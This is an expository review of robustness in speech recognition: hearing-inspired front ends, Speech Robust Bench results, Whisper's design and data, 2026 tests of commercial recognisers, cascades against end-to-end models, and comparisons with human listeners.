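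With μ = 0.2, a channel that falls from 10 to 6 gets an output of 2. Shah and Raj give μ as 2, presumably a misprint, since a masked sound would then come out louder than the one that masks it. After some smoothing, a final step takes the 15th root of the result, so a thousandfold increase in power multiplies the output by only 1.6.

**The difference of gammatones** copies lateral suppression, in which activity at one frequency reduces the response to its neighbours. Shah and Raj take a narrow gammatone filter G_1 and a wider one G_α with the same centre, subtract the second from the first, and rescale:

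D(k) = [G_1(k) − G_α(k)] ÷ (sum of the positive differences)

A ganglion cell in the retina makes the same comparison between a spot and its surroundings, but across position instead of frequency. Suppose a filter covers five frequencies. The narrow version has weights of 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the wide one has 0.2 everywhere. Subtracting the wide weights from the narrow ones gives −0.2, 0, 0.4, 0 and −0.2, which rescale to −0.5, 0, 1, 0 and −0.5.

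A component of strength 4 at the filter's centre gives a response of 4 if nothing else is present. If a component of strength 6 appears two steps higher, the response falls to 4 − 3 = 1. The filter centred on the stronger component gives 6 − 2 = 4. The ratio between the two has therefore gone from 6 to 4 to 4 to 1 before the final cube root, so the stronger peak stands out more. A flat spectrum gives zero because the weights sum to zero.

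### From hearing-based features to simple spectrograms

Features based on hearing were standard for decades. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) are computed by transforming the log-mel values, and they describe the overall shape of the spectrum in a few numbers. Perceptual linear prediction (PLP) uses other facts about hearing and also gives a compact description. These features suited the statistical models of the time, which performed poorly with many correlated inputs.

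Speech recognisers modelled on human hearing weren't especially robust. Ager, Cvetković and Sollich (2013), in *Phoneme Classification in High-Dimensional Linear Feature Domains*, found that PLP gave the fewest errors on single speech sounds in quiet, but features taken directly from the waveform did better at signal-to-noise ratios below 18 decibels. Yousafzai, Cvetković and colleagues (2014), in *A Subband-Based SVM Front-End for Robust ASR*, used separate classifiers for different frequency bands of the waveform and beat MFCCs at ratios below 12 decibels. They argued that the compact features did worse because they remove redundancy that listeners need in noise. Their own design also drew on a theory of human hearing, Harvey Fletcher's proposal that people decode narrow frequency bands almost independently.

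More detailed models of the cochlea exist, and *Machines hear better when they have ears* (2018) compares five of them as inputs to networks that remove noise from speech. But these models are slow. In *A convolutional neural-network model of human cochlear mechanics and filter tuning*, Baby, Van Den Broucke and Verhulst (2020) trained a CNN to imitate one because the original could not run in real time. Meanwhile, developers of speech recognisers had moved to large networks that learn their own features from log-mel spectrograms or raw sound.

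### Speech Robust Bench

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, built a test with 114 conditions, a rough equivalent of ImageNet-C for speech. They added noise, echoes and effects such as changes of speed and pitch to clean recordings of audiobooks and TED talks. They also included real recordings of accented speakers, dinner parties and meetings, as well as adversarial attacks. The basic measure is word error rate (WER) degradation:

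WERD = WER on distorted speech − WER on clean speech

A recogniser that goes from 5% to 25% has a WERD of 20 points. The normalised form divides this by a score for how badly the distortion damages the sound:

NWERD = WERD ÷ damage to sound quality

The damage score comes from two programs that predict how people would rate a recording. The mildest loss of sampling rate scores about 14 and the heaviest white noise about 101, so ten extra errors per hundred words count seven times as much in the first case. The reasoning is that nearly clean speech should be easier to recognise.

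The two programs can give very different damage scores. For slightly slowed speech, one gives 18 and the other 86. Raw WERD therefore deserves as much attention as the normalised figure.

### Eight front ends on one small recogniser

Shah and Raj, who both worked on the benchmark too, used it to compare front ends with the rest of the recogniser held almost constant. They trained networks on 960 hours of English audiobooks (LibriSpeech), 452 hours of TED talks (TEDLIUM) or 917 hours of Spanish audiobooks. The smaller network was a Conformer with 13 million weights, a transformer with added convolution. These are its results after training on LibriSpeech:

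| Front end | Clean WER | WERD |
|---|---|---|
| Gammatone | 4.65 | 20.02 |
| Difference of gammatones | 5.27 | 21.03 |
| Plain log spectrogram | 4.66 | 21.93 |
| Gammatone with frequency masking | 5.02 | 22.21 |
| Power-normalised | 5.69 | 22.84 |
| Log-mel | 5.25 | 23.73 |
| Frequency masking alone | 5.71 | 26.75 |
| MFCC | 8.31 | 33.84 |

Gammatone features made the recogniser more accurate on clean speech and cut its degradation by 3.7 points. This is a real gain in robustness by the standard of Taori and colleagues.

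However, the plain log spectrogram, which does not model the cochlea, achieved almost half of that gain. It keeps about five times as many numbers per frame as the 80-channel features, so part of log-mel's disadvantage may be lost detail. The gammatone features also use a cube root where log-mel uses a logarithm, so the filters may not account for all of the remaining gain. Mel filters followed by a cube root would have been a useful control.

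Imitating the ear more closely did not reliably help either. Deleting masked frequencies made the recogniser worse, with or without gammatone filters. The power-normalised features, which were designed to resist noise, did only slightly better than log-mel features.

### The larger recogniser

Shah and Raj also trained a Branchformer, another variant of the transformer, with 104 million weights. Its WERD shows a different order:

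| Training data | Log-mel | Gammatone | Difference of gammatones |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 16.54 | 17.37 | 16.93 |
| TEDLIUM | 28.89 | 29.42 | 30.72 |
| Spanish audiobooks | 25.59 | not reported | 28.44 |

Log-mel had the lowest degradation in all three rows. On LibriSpeech the differences mean little, because log-mel's clean WER was about half a point higher (3.66, against 3.11 for gammatone and 3.12 for the difference of gammatones). Adding clean WER and degradation gives nearly equal error rates in the distorted conditions, at 20.2, 20.5 and 20.1 respectively. Log-mel and gammatone also had equal normalised scores on LibriSpeech, at 0.266, and gammatone was ahead by only 0.01 on TEDLIUM.

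According to the paper's abstract, the difference of gammatones has "significantly better robustness" than log-mel, and gammatone features have better accuracy and better robustness to ordinary noise. For ordinary noise, both claims hold for the small network, but for the large network the first fails and the advantage described in the second mostly disappears. The tables give a single figure for each network, with no margin of error.

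The architecture changed along with the network's size, so the result could be due to the Branchformer's design or to a large network learning what the gammatone filters supply. Testing a Branchformer with 13 million weights would have separated these explanations. Changing the network lowered log-mel's degradation by 7.2 points, about twice as much as the best change of front end.

Results from another study fit the idea that modelling human hearing helps most when resources are scarce. *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models* (2026) compares a fixed filterbank with a front end that learns its filters from raw sound. With a small training set, the fixed filters gave fewer errors on nearly every class of speech sound. After the networks were pretrained on a larger dataset, the learned filters did better on most classes. Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" predicts this pattern, but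 the experiment varied the amount of data, whereas Shah and Raj's two LibriSpeech networks had the same data.

### Adversarial attacks

The hearing-based features helped more against attacks. Shah and Raj used projected gradient descent to make the recognisers produce as many errors as possible. At every attack strength, performance degraded least with the difference of gammatones and most with log-mel. The plain log spectrogram came second, ahead of the gammatone and masking features, so resemblance to the ear doesn't explain the whole ranking.

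A second attack tries to make the recogniser output a phrase of the attacker's choice, and hides its noise at frequencies where speech would mask it for a human listener. When the small network used log-mel features, the speech had about 135 times the power of the noise the attack needed. With the difference of gammatones, the speech had only about 7 times the noise's power, and a listener would easily notice the noise. The difference of gammatones gave the large network a similar advantage, as the attack needed about 14 times as much noise power as it did with log-mel.

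The front end made the attack on the small network louder but did not stop it from producing the exact target phrase. The test used only ten recordings.

Both attacks use gradients, so gradient masking could explain some of the protection. Shah and Raj suspect this for FreqMask, whose output jumps when a frequency crosses the threshold. The cube root might also mask gradients, because its slope becomes infinite at zero and the difference filters can output values near zero.

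As in vision, a speech recogniser's resistance to noise often doesn't predict its resistance to attacks. In Speech Robust Bench, the large version of wav2vec 2.0, which learns its features from the raw waveform, performed much worse than Whisper on speech with noise, accents or echoes. But attacks computed for each recording raised its WER by 31 points, compared with 54 for the large version of Whisper.

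### Learning the talker along with the words

People understand a familiar voice more easily than an unfamiliar one, but speech recognisers are mostly trained to ignore who is talking. In *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments*, Alavilli, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a network to identify the talker and the words together. The design is modelled on an ability of human listeners rather than on the mechanics of the ear.

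Their system is partly modular. A frozen copy of Whisper's base version turns each moment of speech into 512 numbers, and a frozen speaker-recognition network, ECAPA-TDNN, adds 192 numbers about the voice. A small transformer receives all 704 and learns both to transcribe the words letter by letter and to identify which of 200 people is talking. Its training objective is the sum of the losses on the two tasks.

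The researchers mixed 1,000 recordings with the babble of eight other voices and measured the character error rate, which is the WER formula applied to letters. Whisper did better than the joint model on clean speech, and the two were similar in light babble. Whisper's error rate rose much faster once the signal-to-noise ratio fell to about 5 decibels. At −10 decibels, where the babble has ten times the power of the speech, Whisper's error rate was about 3 and the joint model's was about 1.

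At −10 decibels, the joint model did no better than an empty transcript, which also has an error rate of exactly 1 because every letter counts as a deletion. Whisper did worse because it output text that wasn't spoken. Substitutions and deletions can't contribute more than 1 to the error rate, so Whisper must have inserted at least two letters for every letter spoken. The results at milder levels of babble are better evidence of recognition.

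The second test used speech with most of its natural sound removed. Noise-vocoded speech keeps only the rise and fall of loudness in a few frequency bands, much as a cochlear implant does, and fills each band with noise. Sine-wave speech replaces the voice's main resonances with pure tones. The joint model beat Whisper on sine-wave speech and on vocoded speech with one or four bands, where Whisper's error rate reached almost 2. Whisper was slightly better with 16 or 64 bands. Ahadzi and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which human listeners understood speech from three bands almost perfectly.

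A control model had the same transformer and letter-by-letter output as the joint model but no voice information. In heavy babble it did better than the original Whisper and worse than the joint model, so the change of output explains part of the gain. The rest may have little to do with following a voice, because the joint model had a second network's description of the sound as well as a second task, and the control had neither. The joint model also kept its advantage on vocoded and sine-wave speech, in which, as the researchers point out, the talker is unrecognisable. Training the same network on all 704 numbers without the talker task would show whether learning to identify people matters.

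### Hearing-based front ends in larger recognisers

More recent work has tried hearing-based inputs with larger or more general models. *Representing Speech Through Autoregressive Prediction of Cochlear Tokens* (2025) describes a model that learns from speech converted to a cochleagram and then to a sequence of codes from a set of 8,192. Ahadzi and colleagues compared inputs more directly by replacing the log-mel input of Whisper's small version with a hearing-based one and fine-tuning the model on recordings of children talking about science.

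Their front end splits the sound into 80 bands and tracks each band's loudness, called its envelope. It calculates the envelope as VOneNet calculates a complex cell's response, by combining the band's signal with a copy shifted by a quarter of a cycle. It then smooths away changes faster than 25 per second, because syllables arrive about four times a second and many cues to individual speech sounds are not much faster.

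The last step, per-channel energy normalisation, resembles light adaptation in the retina. It divides a band's energy E by a running average M of its recent energy:

output = ( E ÷ (ε + M)^α + δ )^r − δ^r

where ε is a tiny constant and training adjusts α, δ and r for each band. At the starting values of 0.98, 2 and 0.5, if E and M both rise from 100 to 1,000, the output rises by only about 4%. A child who moves away from the microphone therefore changes the input much less than in a plain spectrogram.

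With the same fine-tuning, WER fell from 13.16% with log-mel to 11.99% with envelopes alone, and to 11.08% with the learned normalisation. So a general model can benefit from a new front end even after its main training. But the researchers appear to have chosen the best of more than a dozen variants by their scores on the test recordings, which would make that variant look better than it is. The results were also oddly sensitive to detail. In one version, leaving out frequencies below 150 Hz raised WER from 11.47% to 13.75%, an increase larger than the entire reduction from the new front end.

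Other results suggest that the exact front end matters less in larger models. In *MelT*, Camargo (2026) replaced Whisper's front end with a faster approximation without retraining the network. The word error rate stayed statistically equivalent only in the medium-sized and larger versions. Camargo also cites an earlier conclusion that trainable front ends don't consistently beat fixed mel filters.

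Some structure of this kind may emerge without being designed in. *Orukeet* (2026) describes fitting Gabor functions, the striped patches used in VOneNet, to 24,576 small filters inside a recogniser with 600 million weights. The typical error was about 6% in the better-fitting half. However, each filter has only nine numbers, so a flexible function could fit many of the filters fairly well by chance.

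Ahadzi and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the same collection of children's speech and added no noise, so their experiment measures adaptation to a new group of speakers more than robustness to unfamiliar conditions. Testing both fine-tuned networks on Speech Robust Bench would show whether the new front end also helps with noise and echoes absent from the fine-tuning data.

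## General speech models, cascades and end-to-end models

Whisper, the general recogniser whose front end Ahadzi and colleagues replaced, has a plain log-mel input and a standard transformer. OpenAI relied on varied training data to make it robust, as it had with CLIP. But developers often combine a recogniser with other programs, such as a speech detector that runs before it or a language model that works from its transcript. Either arrangement can lose information that a robust recogniser would have kept.

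### From sound to text in Whisper

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that processes sound in 30-second segments. The log-mel step turns each segment into 3,000 frames of 80 numbers each. Two small convolutional layers reduce the frames to 1,500 lists of numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds. A transformer called the encoder then updates each list using all the others, much as a vision transformer does with image patches.

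A second transformer, the decoder, writes the text piece by piece, where a piece is a word or part of one. At each step it uses the encoder's output and the text so far to give every possible next piece a probability. Training raises the probability of the correct transcript:

p(transcript | sound) = p(w_1 | sound) × p(w_2 | w_1, sound) × p(w_3 | w_1, w_2, sound) × …

If a cough covers the last word of "turn the kitchen light off", the earlier words still make "off" likely. When there is no speech, the decoder relies almost entirely on learned patterns in text, which helps explain why Whisper sometimes outputs sentences that nobody said.

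Whisper's decoder writes a few control markers before the words. They specify the language (one of 99) or the absence of speech, whether to transcribe or translate into English, and whether to include timestamps. One network therefore does several jobs that developers had usually given to separate programs. For recordings longer than 30 seconds, the timestamps determine where the next 30-second window starts.

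Whisper depends heavily on the 30-second format, and its standard software pads shorter recordings with silence. In *Moonshine*, Jeffries, King and colleagues (2024) ran the smallest English version on clean audiobooks without this padding. Its word error rate (WER) rose from 5.21% to 107.38%, with many repeated words. With a different way of numbering the time steps, it rose only to 18.45%. Their own recogniser, Moonshine, accepts clips of varying length but often repeats itself on clips shorter than a second, which made up less than 0.5% of its training data. A clip of clear speech can thus be out-of-distribution (OOD) because of its length alone.

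### Training on 680,000 hours

OpenAI collected 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. About 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations. Radford and colleagues wanted varied audio but consistently good transcripts, so they removed transcripts in the wrong language and those that looked like the output of other speech recognisers, such as transcripts entirely in capitals. They trained the original models without artificially distorted recordings, but masked parts of the spectrograms when training a later version, Large V2.

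Radford and colleagues compared Large V2 with a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained to transcribe LibriSpeech, the collection of audiobooks. Whisper had not trained on the training sets of any of these collections:

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 WER | Whisper WER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Sentences read by volunteers (Common Voice) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Interviews with African American speakers (CORAAL) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
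| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Meetings, distant microphone (AMI) | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average of 13 sets other than clean LibriSpeech | 29.3% | 12.8% |

On average, Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors than wav2vec 2.0 on the 13 other sets. Calculating effective robustness with LibriSpeech as the ordinary test favours Whisper, for the same reason that using ImageNet favoured models trained on other photographs. Whisper's lower error rates on the other sets are still a real advantage, though some of it may come from the decoder's knowledge of language, because wav2vec 2.0 ran without a language model.

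The pattern was similar in noise. Many of 14 recognisers trained wholly or partly on LibriSpeech beat Whisper on nearly clean LibriSpeech recordings, but all did worse than Whisper once crowded-pub noise came within 10 decibels of the speech.

Radford and colleagues measured the effect of the amount of data by training the same medium-sized model on samples of the collection. Average WER on 12 English datasets was 30.5% with about 3,400 hours, 14.4% with 13,600, 10.9% with 54,500 and 9.9% with the full collection. The last twelvefold increase reduced WER by only one point in English but by about seven in other languages. Because the design was constant, the experiment is good evidence that the data produced much of Whisper's accuracy. It doesn't separate quantity from variety, because a larger sample of the web contains more of both.

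### Leading recognisers in late 2026

Whisper's 2022 results are now a historical baseline. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eleven recognisers run in October and early November 2026, with audio streamed to each as a dictation program would. The researchers' company makes dictation software and is developing its own recogniser, but they released their code and all the transcripts.

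For the noise tests they used 100 audiobook sentences by 100 speakers, which other researchers had replayed in a room and recorded with a distant microphone. For whispering, they used recordings of 107 people reading one well-known passage. These are the WERs for six of the systems:

| System | Clean | Distant microphone | Distant, television on | Distant, babble | Whispered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
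| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.5% | 5.1% | 24.8% | 81.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 3.2% | 8.0% | 29.0% | 85.1% | 2.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 4.3% | 10.1% | 50.4% | 94.9% | 4.0% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 2.3% | 4.8% | 13.2% | 59.6% | 8.1% |
| Whisper Large V3 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 17.7% | 62.5% | 11.5% |
| Zoom Scribe | 2.3% | 7.7% | 10.3% | 38.7% | 25.0% |

A distant microphone alone did little harm to most systems, but babble from other talkers raised every system's WER to at least 38.7%. Most of the errors were missing words. Gemini's main problem with babble was failing to respond. It returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 babble recordings, and its WER on the rest was 40.3%.

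No system was robust in general. Zoom had the lowest WER in babble but a high one on whispers, and GPT-Live-Transcribe was the other way round. The systems' training data may have included both the audiobook sentences and the whispered passage, so the lowest figures could understate the error rates on new speech.

The study provides little evidence about English accents. One person read all of the study's own English material, deliberately mixing American, South Asian, British and Irish pronunciation. Messages mostly in a South Asian accent had about the same WER as the others, but most of them were recorded with a fan running, so the effect of accent can't be separated from that of the noise.

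Arabic dialects were much harder. In their default settings, the systems had WERs of 2.6% to 14.3% on standard Arabic and 48.8% to 61.8% on Emirati Arabic, with 20 clips of each. Some of these errors may only be spelling differences, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling.

### What each boundary loses

Current systems divide the work in three main ways:

| Design | What crosses the boundary | What can get lost | Possible separate repairs |
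|---|---|---|---|
| Speech detector, then recogniser | Sound that the detector classes as speech | Whispers, soft words | Change the detector or its settings |
| Recogniser, then language model (a cascade) | A transcript | Tone, emphasis, the speaker's identity, doubt about a word | Replace either model |
| One model that takes audio directly (an end-to-end model) | No fixed boundary | Whatever training leads the network to ignore | Few without more training |

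A loss at a boundary matters only if the task needs the missing information. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, makes this precise. If A is the sound, T the transcript and Y the correct answer, the extra information in the sound is

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone says "great, another meeting", and sincerity and sarcasm are equally likely given the words. If the tone of voice settles the matter, the sound carries one bit of information about the answer and the transcript carries none, so ΔI is one bit. For a spoken question about the capital of France, a correct transcript contains everything needed and ΔI is about zero.

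### Whispers dropped by a speech detector

A speech detector saves computation and stops a recogniser from writing text during silence. Silero, a widely used detector, estimates the probability that each 32-millisecond stretch of sound is speech. In Mansoor and colleagues' setup, a gate opened when that probability passed 0.5 and closed after about half a second of apparent silence. Whispering doesn't vibrate the vocal cords, so it is easy to mistake for noise. Silero classed only 37% of the stretches in whispered recordings as speech.

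A Whisper system behind this gate had a WER of 42.9% on the 107 speakers when they whispered and 1.0% when they spoke normally. The gate accounts for only part of this difference, since the WER for whispering was still 32.8% with the gate switched off. The server that ran Whisper also had its own speech detector, which the researchers couldn't turn off.

A second Whisper installation, which the researchers controlled fully, gives a cleaner comparison. When Whisper received all the sound, its WER on whispered speech was 11.5%. When Silero first removed apparent silence, the WER was 38.3%. Silero ran in both cases, but in the first it only chose where to cut the recording into segments. If a detector marks pauses without deleting any sound, the recogniser may still be able to correct the detector's mistakes.

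Replacing Silero with another detector, TEN, also worked, giving a WER of only 14.4% with silence removed. Lowering Silero's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 helped much less, reducing the WER from 51.4% to 41.1% in a smaller test of 16 whispered messages from one person.

A repair to another system, Qwen3-ASR, worked better on the same 16 messages. Its server had a speech detector in front of the recogniser, and with the default settings 32.2% of the words were missing. The researchers lowered the detector's threshold and made it wait longer before marking the end of speech, which cut the missing words to 5.7%. This didn't make the system write text during silence or measurably worsen its results on ordinary speech. The recogniser hadn't changed, so most of the apparent weakness in recognising whispers came from the detector.

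Only someone who controls the relevant part can make such repairs. Zoom and AssemblyAI also omitted about a quarter of the whispered words in this test. Changing the settings that determine when a speaker has finished helped only slightly. Outsiders can't tell whether these services lose the words in a detector or in the recogniser.

Sending all audio to Whisper also causes errors. On ten recordings without speech, OpenAI's hosted Whisper-1 produced text every time, often "Thank you for watching", and the installation that received all the sound produced a stray full stop or word on six. Dropping silence with Silero prevented this. Whisper's marker for the absence of speech is evidently not reliable enough to replace a separate speech detector.

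Software around the model can also limit invented text without discarding sound in advance. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (Wright, Liberman and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper on nearly ten hours of poetry readings and discussions. The fast Turbo version added 1,601 words or other pieces of text after the recordings had ended. With two options turned on that use word timings to find and skip suspicious stretches, it added none, and its WER fell from 11.2% to 9.5%. Whisper's output varies somewhat between runs, so the size of the WER improvement is less certain than the removal of the extra text.

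### Cascades in babble

Billa's February 2026 study compares cascades with four end-to-end models: Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox, Phi-4-Multimodal and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every cascade used Whisper for transcription. For each of the three open models, Billa also built a cascade around the same or a very similar language model, so that differences in reasoning would not be mistaken for differences in handling sound.

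Three of the tasks needed little more than the words: sorting news by topic, judging whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and answering commonsense questions. Synthetic voices read the material aloud. Billa then mixed babble into recordings from two of these voices, at up to the same power as the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels).

At 0 decibels, the main cascade, which paired Whisper with Qwen2.5, lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points across the three tasks. The end-to-end models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on the film reviews and commonsense questions. The ranges cover different sets of tasks, so their ends shouldn't be compared directly. The film reviews allow a direct comparison (the cascade's accuracies follow from the published differences):

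| Film reviews | Clean | Babble at 0 dB | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.4% | 80.2% | −10.2 |
| Whisper with Qwen2.5 | 88.4% | 85.8% | −2.6 |
| Gemini's lead | +2.0 | −5.6 | −7.6 |

A developer who chose between them based on accuracy on clean recordings would pick Gemini, which is the less accurate of the two in a noisy room. The two systems also use different language models, so the way they handle sound may not explain the whole difference. Google has since released newer Gemini models.

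The result is weak evidence for narrow modules, because the module that handled the noise was Whisper, itself a general model. Billa tested another cascade with a smaller Whisper, but none with a narrow recogniser. Since recognisers trained on LibriSpeech deteriorate faster in noise, a cascade built on one might well have lost its advantage. The modular design did let Billa combine a robust recogniser with any language model without retraining either.

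End-to-end models should do better when the answer depends on the voice. Billa tested this with natural recordings from television programmes. Gemini was better than the main cascade at detecting sarcasm (68.1% against 60.0%), but the two were almost equal at naming emotions (51.9% and 51.8%). The open end-to-end models were worse than the cascade at naming emotions, and only one beat it at detecting sarcasm, by one point. Billa did not add babble to these recordings, so it is unclear whether Gemini's advantage with sarcasm would hold in a noisy room.

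### Hidden transcripts in end-to-end models

Ultravox, an end-to-end model, behaved almost exactly like a cascade with the same language model. The two agreed on news topics with a kappa of 0.93, and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. In one commonsense question, both turned "a mountie" into "Amante", lost the clue that the scene was in Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. Ultravox made this error despite having direct access to the sound.

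Billa also found traces of a transcript inside Ultravox. Decoding its last layer as text gave recognisable fragments of what the speaker had said, and 34% of the pieces matched the true transcript. Ultravox may therefore do something like a cascade's two jobs in sequence, without an explicit boundary between them.

Billa tested whether the model needs this text by removing the directions in its internal signals that best predicted the words. Ultravox's accuracy on news topics fell from 82.9% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 78.9%. Guessing among the four topics would score 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Billa removed the directions while the model was writing its answer as well as while it was processing the sound. This may have damaged its ability to write, which would lower its accuracy even if it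 didn't need the text.

The evidence that Ultravox neglects tone of voice is somewhat better. Its last layer still contained most of the variation in loudness and some of that in pitch, yet removing both lowered its accuracy on emotions only from 40.8% to 37.7%. Billa concludes that the training is at fault rather than the design, and suggests training on pairs of recordings with the same words in different tones. If that works, not converting speech to text first would become a real advantage.

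### Whisper against training on the target recordings

A general speech model isn't always more robust than a narrow one. Researchers who study how children learn language record whole days with a device that the child wears, and the recordings are full of distant voices, overlapping speech and household noise. *Challenges in Automated Processing of Speech from Child Wearables* (Kunze, Métais and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-year attempt to improve a program that labels each speaker as the child wearing the recorder, another child, a woman or a man. The program doesn't transcribe words.

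They compared a network trained from scratch on such recordings with one that used frozen Whisper features and learned only the final stages. They measured both with an F-score, which works like the Dice score for medical scans but compares stretches of time instead of voxels.

| Labels from | Child with recorder | Other children | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 68.2 | 30.5 | 41.2 | 63.7 | 50.9 |
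| Whisper features (small version) | 68.4 | 20.6 | 56.7 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| Second human annotator | 79.7 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 71.5 | 69.8 |

Whisper's features helped most with men's voices, which were rare in the training recordings, but they did worse on other children. Kunze and colleagues suspect Whisper's training data contained few children's voices. Both programs scored well below the second annotator, whose score shows that even trained people often disagree about these recordings.

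As noise increased, the two programs' accuracy fell in much the same way, so the ready-made features from Whisper's varied training gave no visible extra protection on this task. However, the network trained from scratch had already encountered household noise in training. The comparison also used Whisper's base version, which was less accurate than the small one, and kept its weights frozen. Fine-tuning the whole model might have given a different result.

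Whisper's features were more useful when labelled recordings were scarce, as pretraining was for medical scans. With 10% of the training data, using these features gave a score of 42%, compared with 35% for the network trained from scratch. By about 420 hours of recordings, both approaches scored roughly 48%. Changes to the architecture and to the balance of voices brought little or no improvement. Kunze and colleagues, citing Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", now hope to improve results with more labelled recordings.

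### People and recognisers in noise

Recognisers had appeared to surpass people long before Whisper. By 2021 the best WER on clean LibriSpeech was 1.4%, compared with 5.8% measured earlier for people. Yet on other recordings, recognisers trained on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as a person. Radford and colleagues argue that the LibriSpeech test measured different skills in recognisers and people, because the recognisers had trained on hundreds of hours of similar audiobooks and the people had little or no such practice. In a fairer comparison on 25 varied recordings, professional transcribers beat Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point.

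For noisy speech, the most useful recent comparison comes from de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*. They asked 20 people to transcribe English recordings averaging 11 seconds, drawn from a set of 30. The speech ranged from 2.5 decibels quieter than the noise to 10 decibels louder. Listeners could pause and replay. The researchers also tried cleaning the noisy recordings with five speech enhancement programs, and the last column shows the results for the one whose output people transcribed most accurately. The scores are word accuracies, or 100% minus the WER:

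| Listener or recogniser | Clean | Noisy | Noisy, then enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 71.2% |

Noise lowered people's accuracy by 9.5 points but lowered Parakeet's by only 2. Parakeet was trained on about 120,000 hours of speech. The older recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and QuartzNet, lost far more accuracy than people did, though their accuracy on clean speech was similar. Parakeet and Whisper also tended to do worse on the recordings that people found difficult.

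The human figure comes from only 60 transcripts of noisy speech. The researchers describe the listeners' backgrounds as diverse but don't say whether English was their first language, so skilled native speakers might score higher. The averages also understate how badly the recognisers sometimes failed, because the researchers counted any accuracy below zero as zero. On a larger set of enhanced recordings, Whisper sometimes repeated itself so much that it made more than 20 errors for every word spoken.

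The last column shows another failure at a boundary between modules. Enhancement helped the two older recognisers but made people, Parakeet and Whisper less accurate. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the newer recognisers were trained on plenty of noisy speech but not on the artefacts that enhancement introduces. A module that helps a weak recogniser can therefore harm a robust one, so a developer who upgrades the recogniser should test whether the system still needs enhancement.

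Other results favour people. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) combines tests of nine volunteers with figures from earlier studies and reports that people recognise about 80% of key words when noise is as loud as speech. A large transformer-based recogniser had an error rate above 80% in heavy noise. This is weaker evidence than de Oliveira's, because the human figure covers only key words and comes partly from earlier studies.

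People also did better than Google's recogniser on speech damaged by a poor radio connection. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a test of speech sent through digital codecs with bursts of transmission errors. People were more accurate in every condition, and their lead grew as the bursts became longer. Recognisers' training data may contain less of this damage than background noise, which would fit the contrast with de Oliveira's results, but the test can't confirm this.

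People can also struggle to understand unusual voices. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) concerns a Czech speaker with impaired control of the speech muscles and a surgical opening in the windpipe. Eight listeners who didn't know the speaker transcribed 25 utterances with an average character error rate of 118%, whereas an empty transcript would score 100%. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%. The best of them reached 42% and significantly outperformed a recogniser adapted to this one voice. That assistant knew what the speaker was likely to say and was used to listening without seeing the speaker's face.
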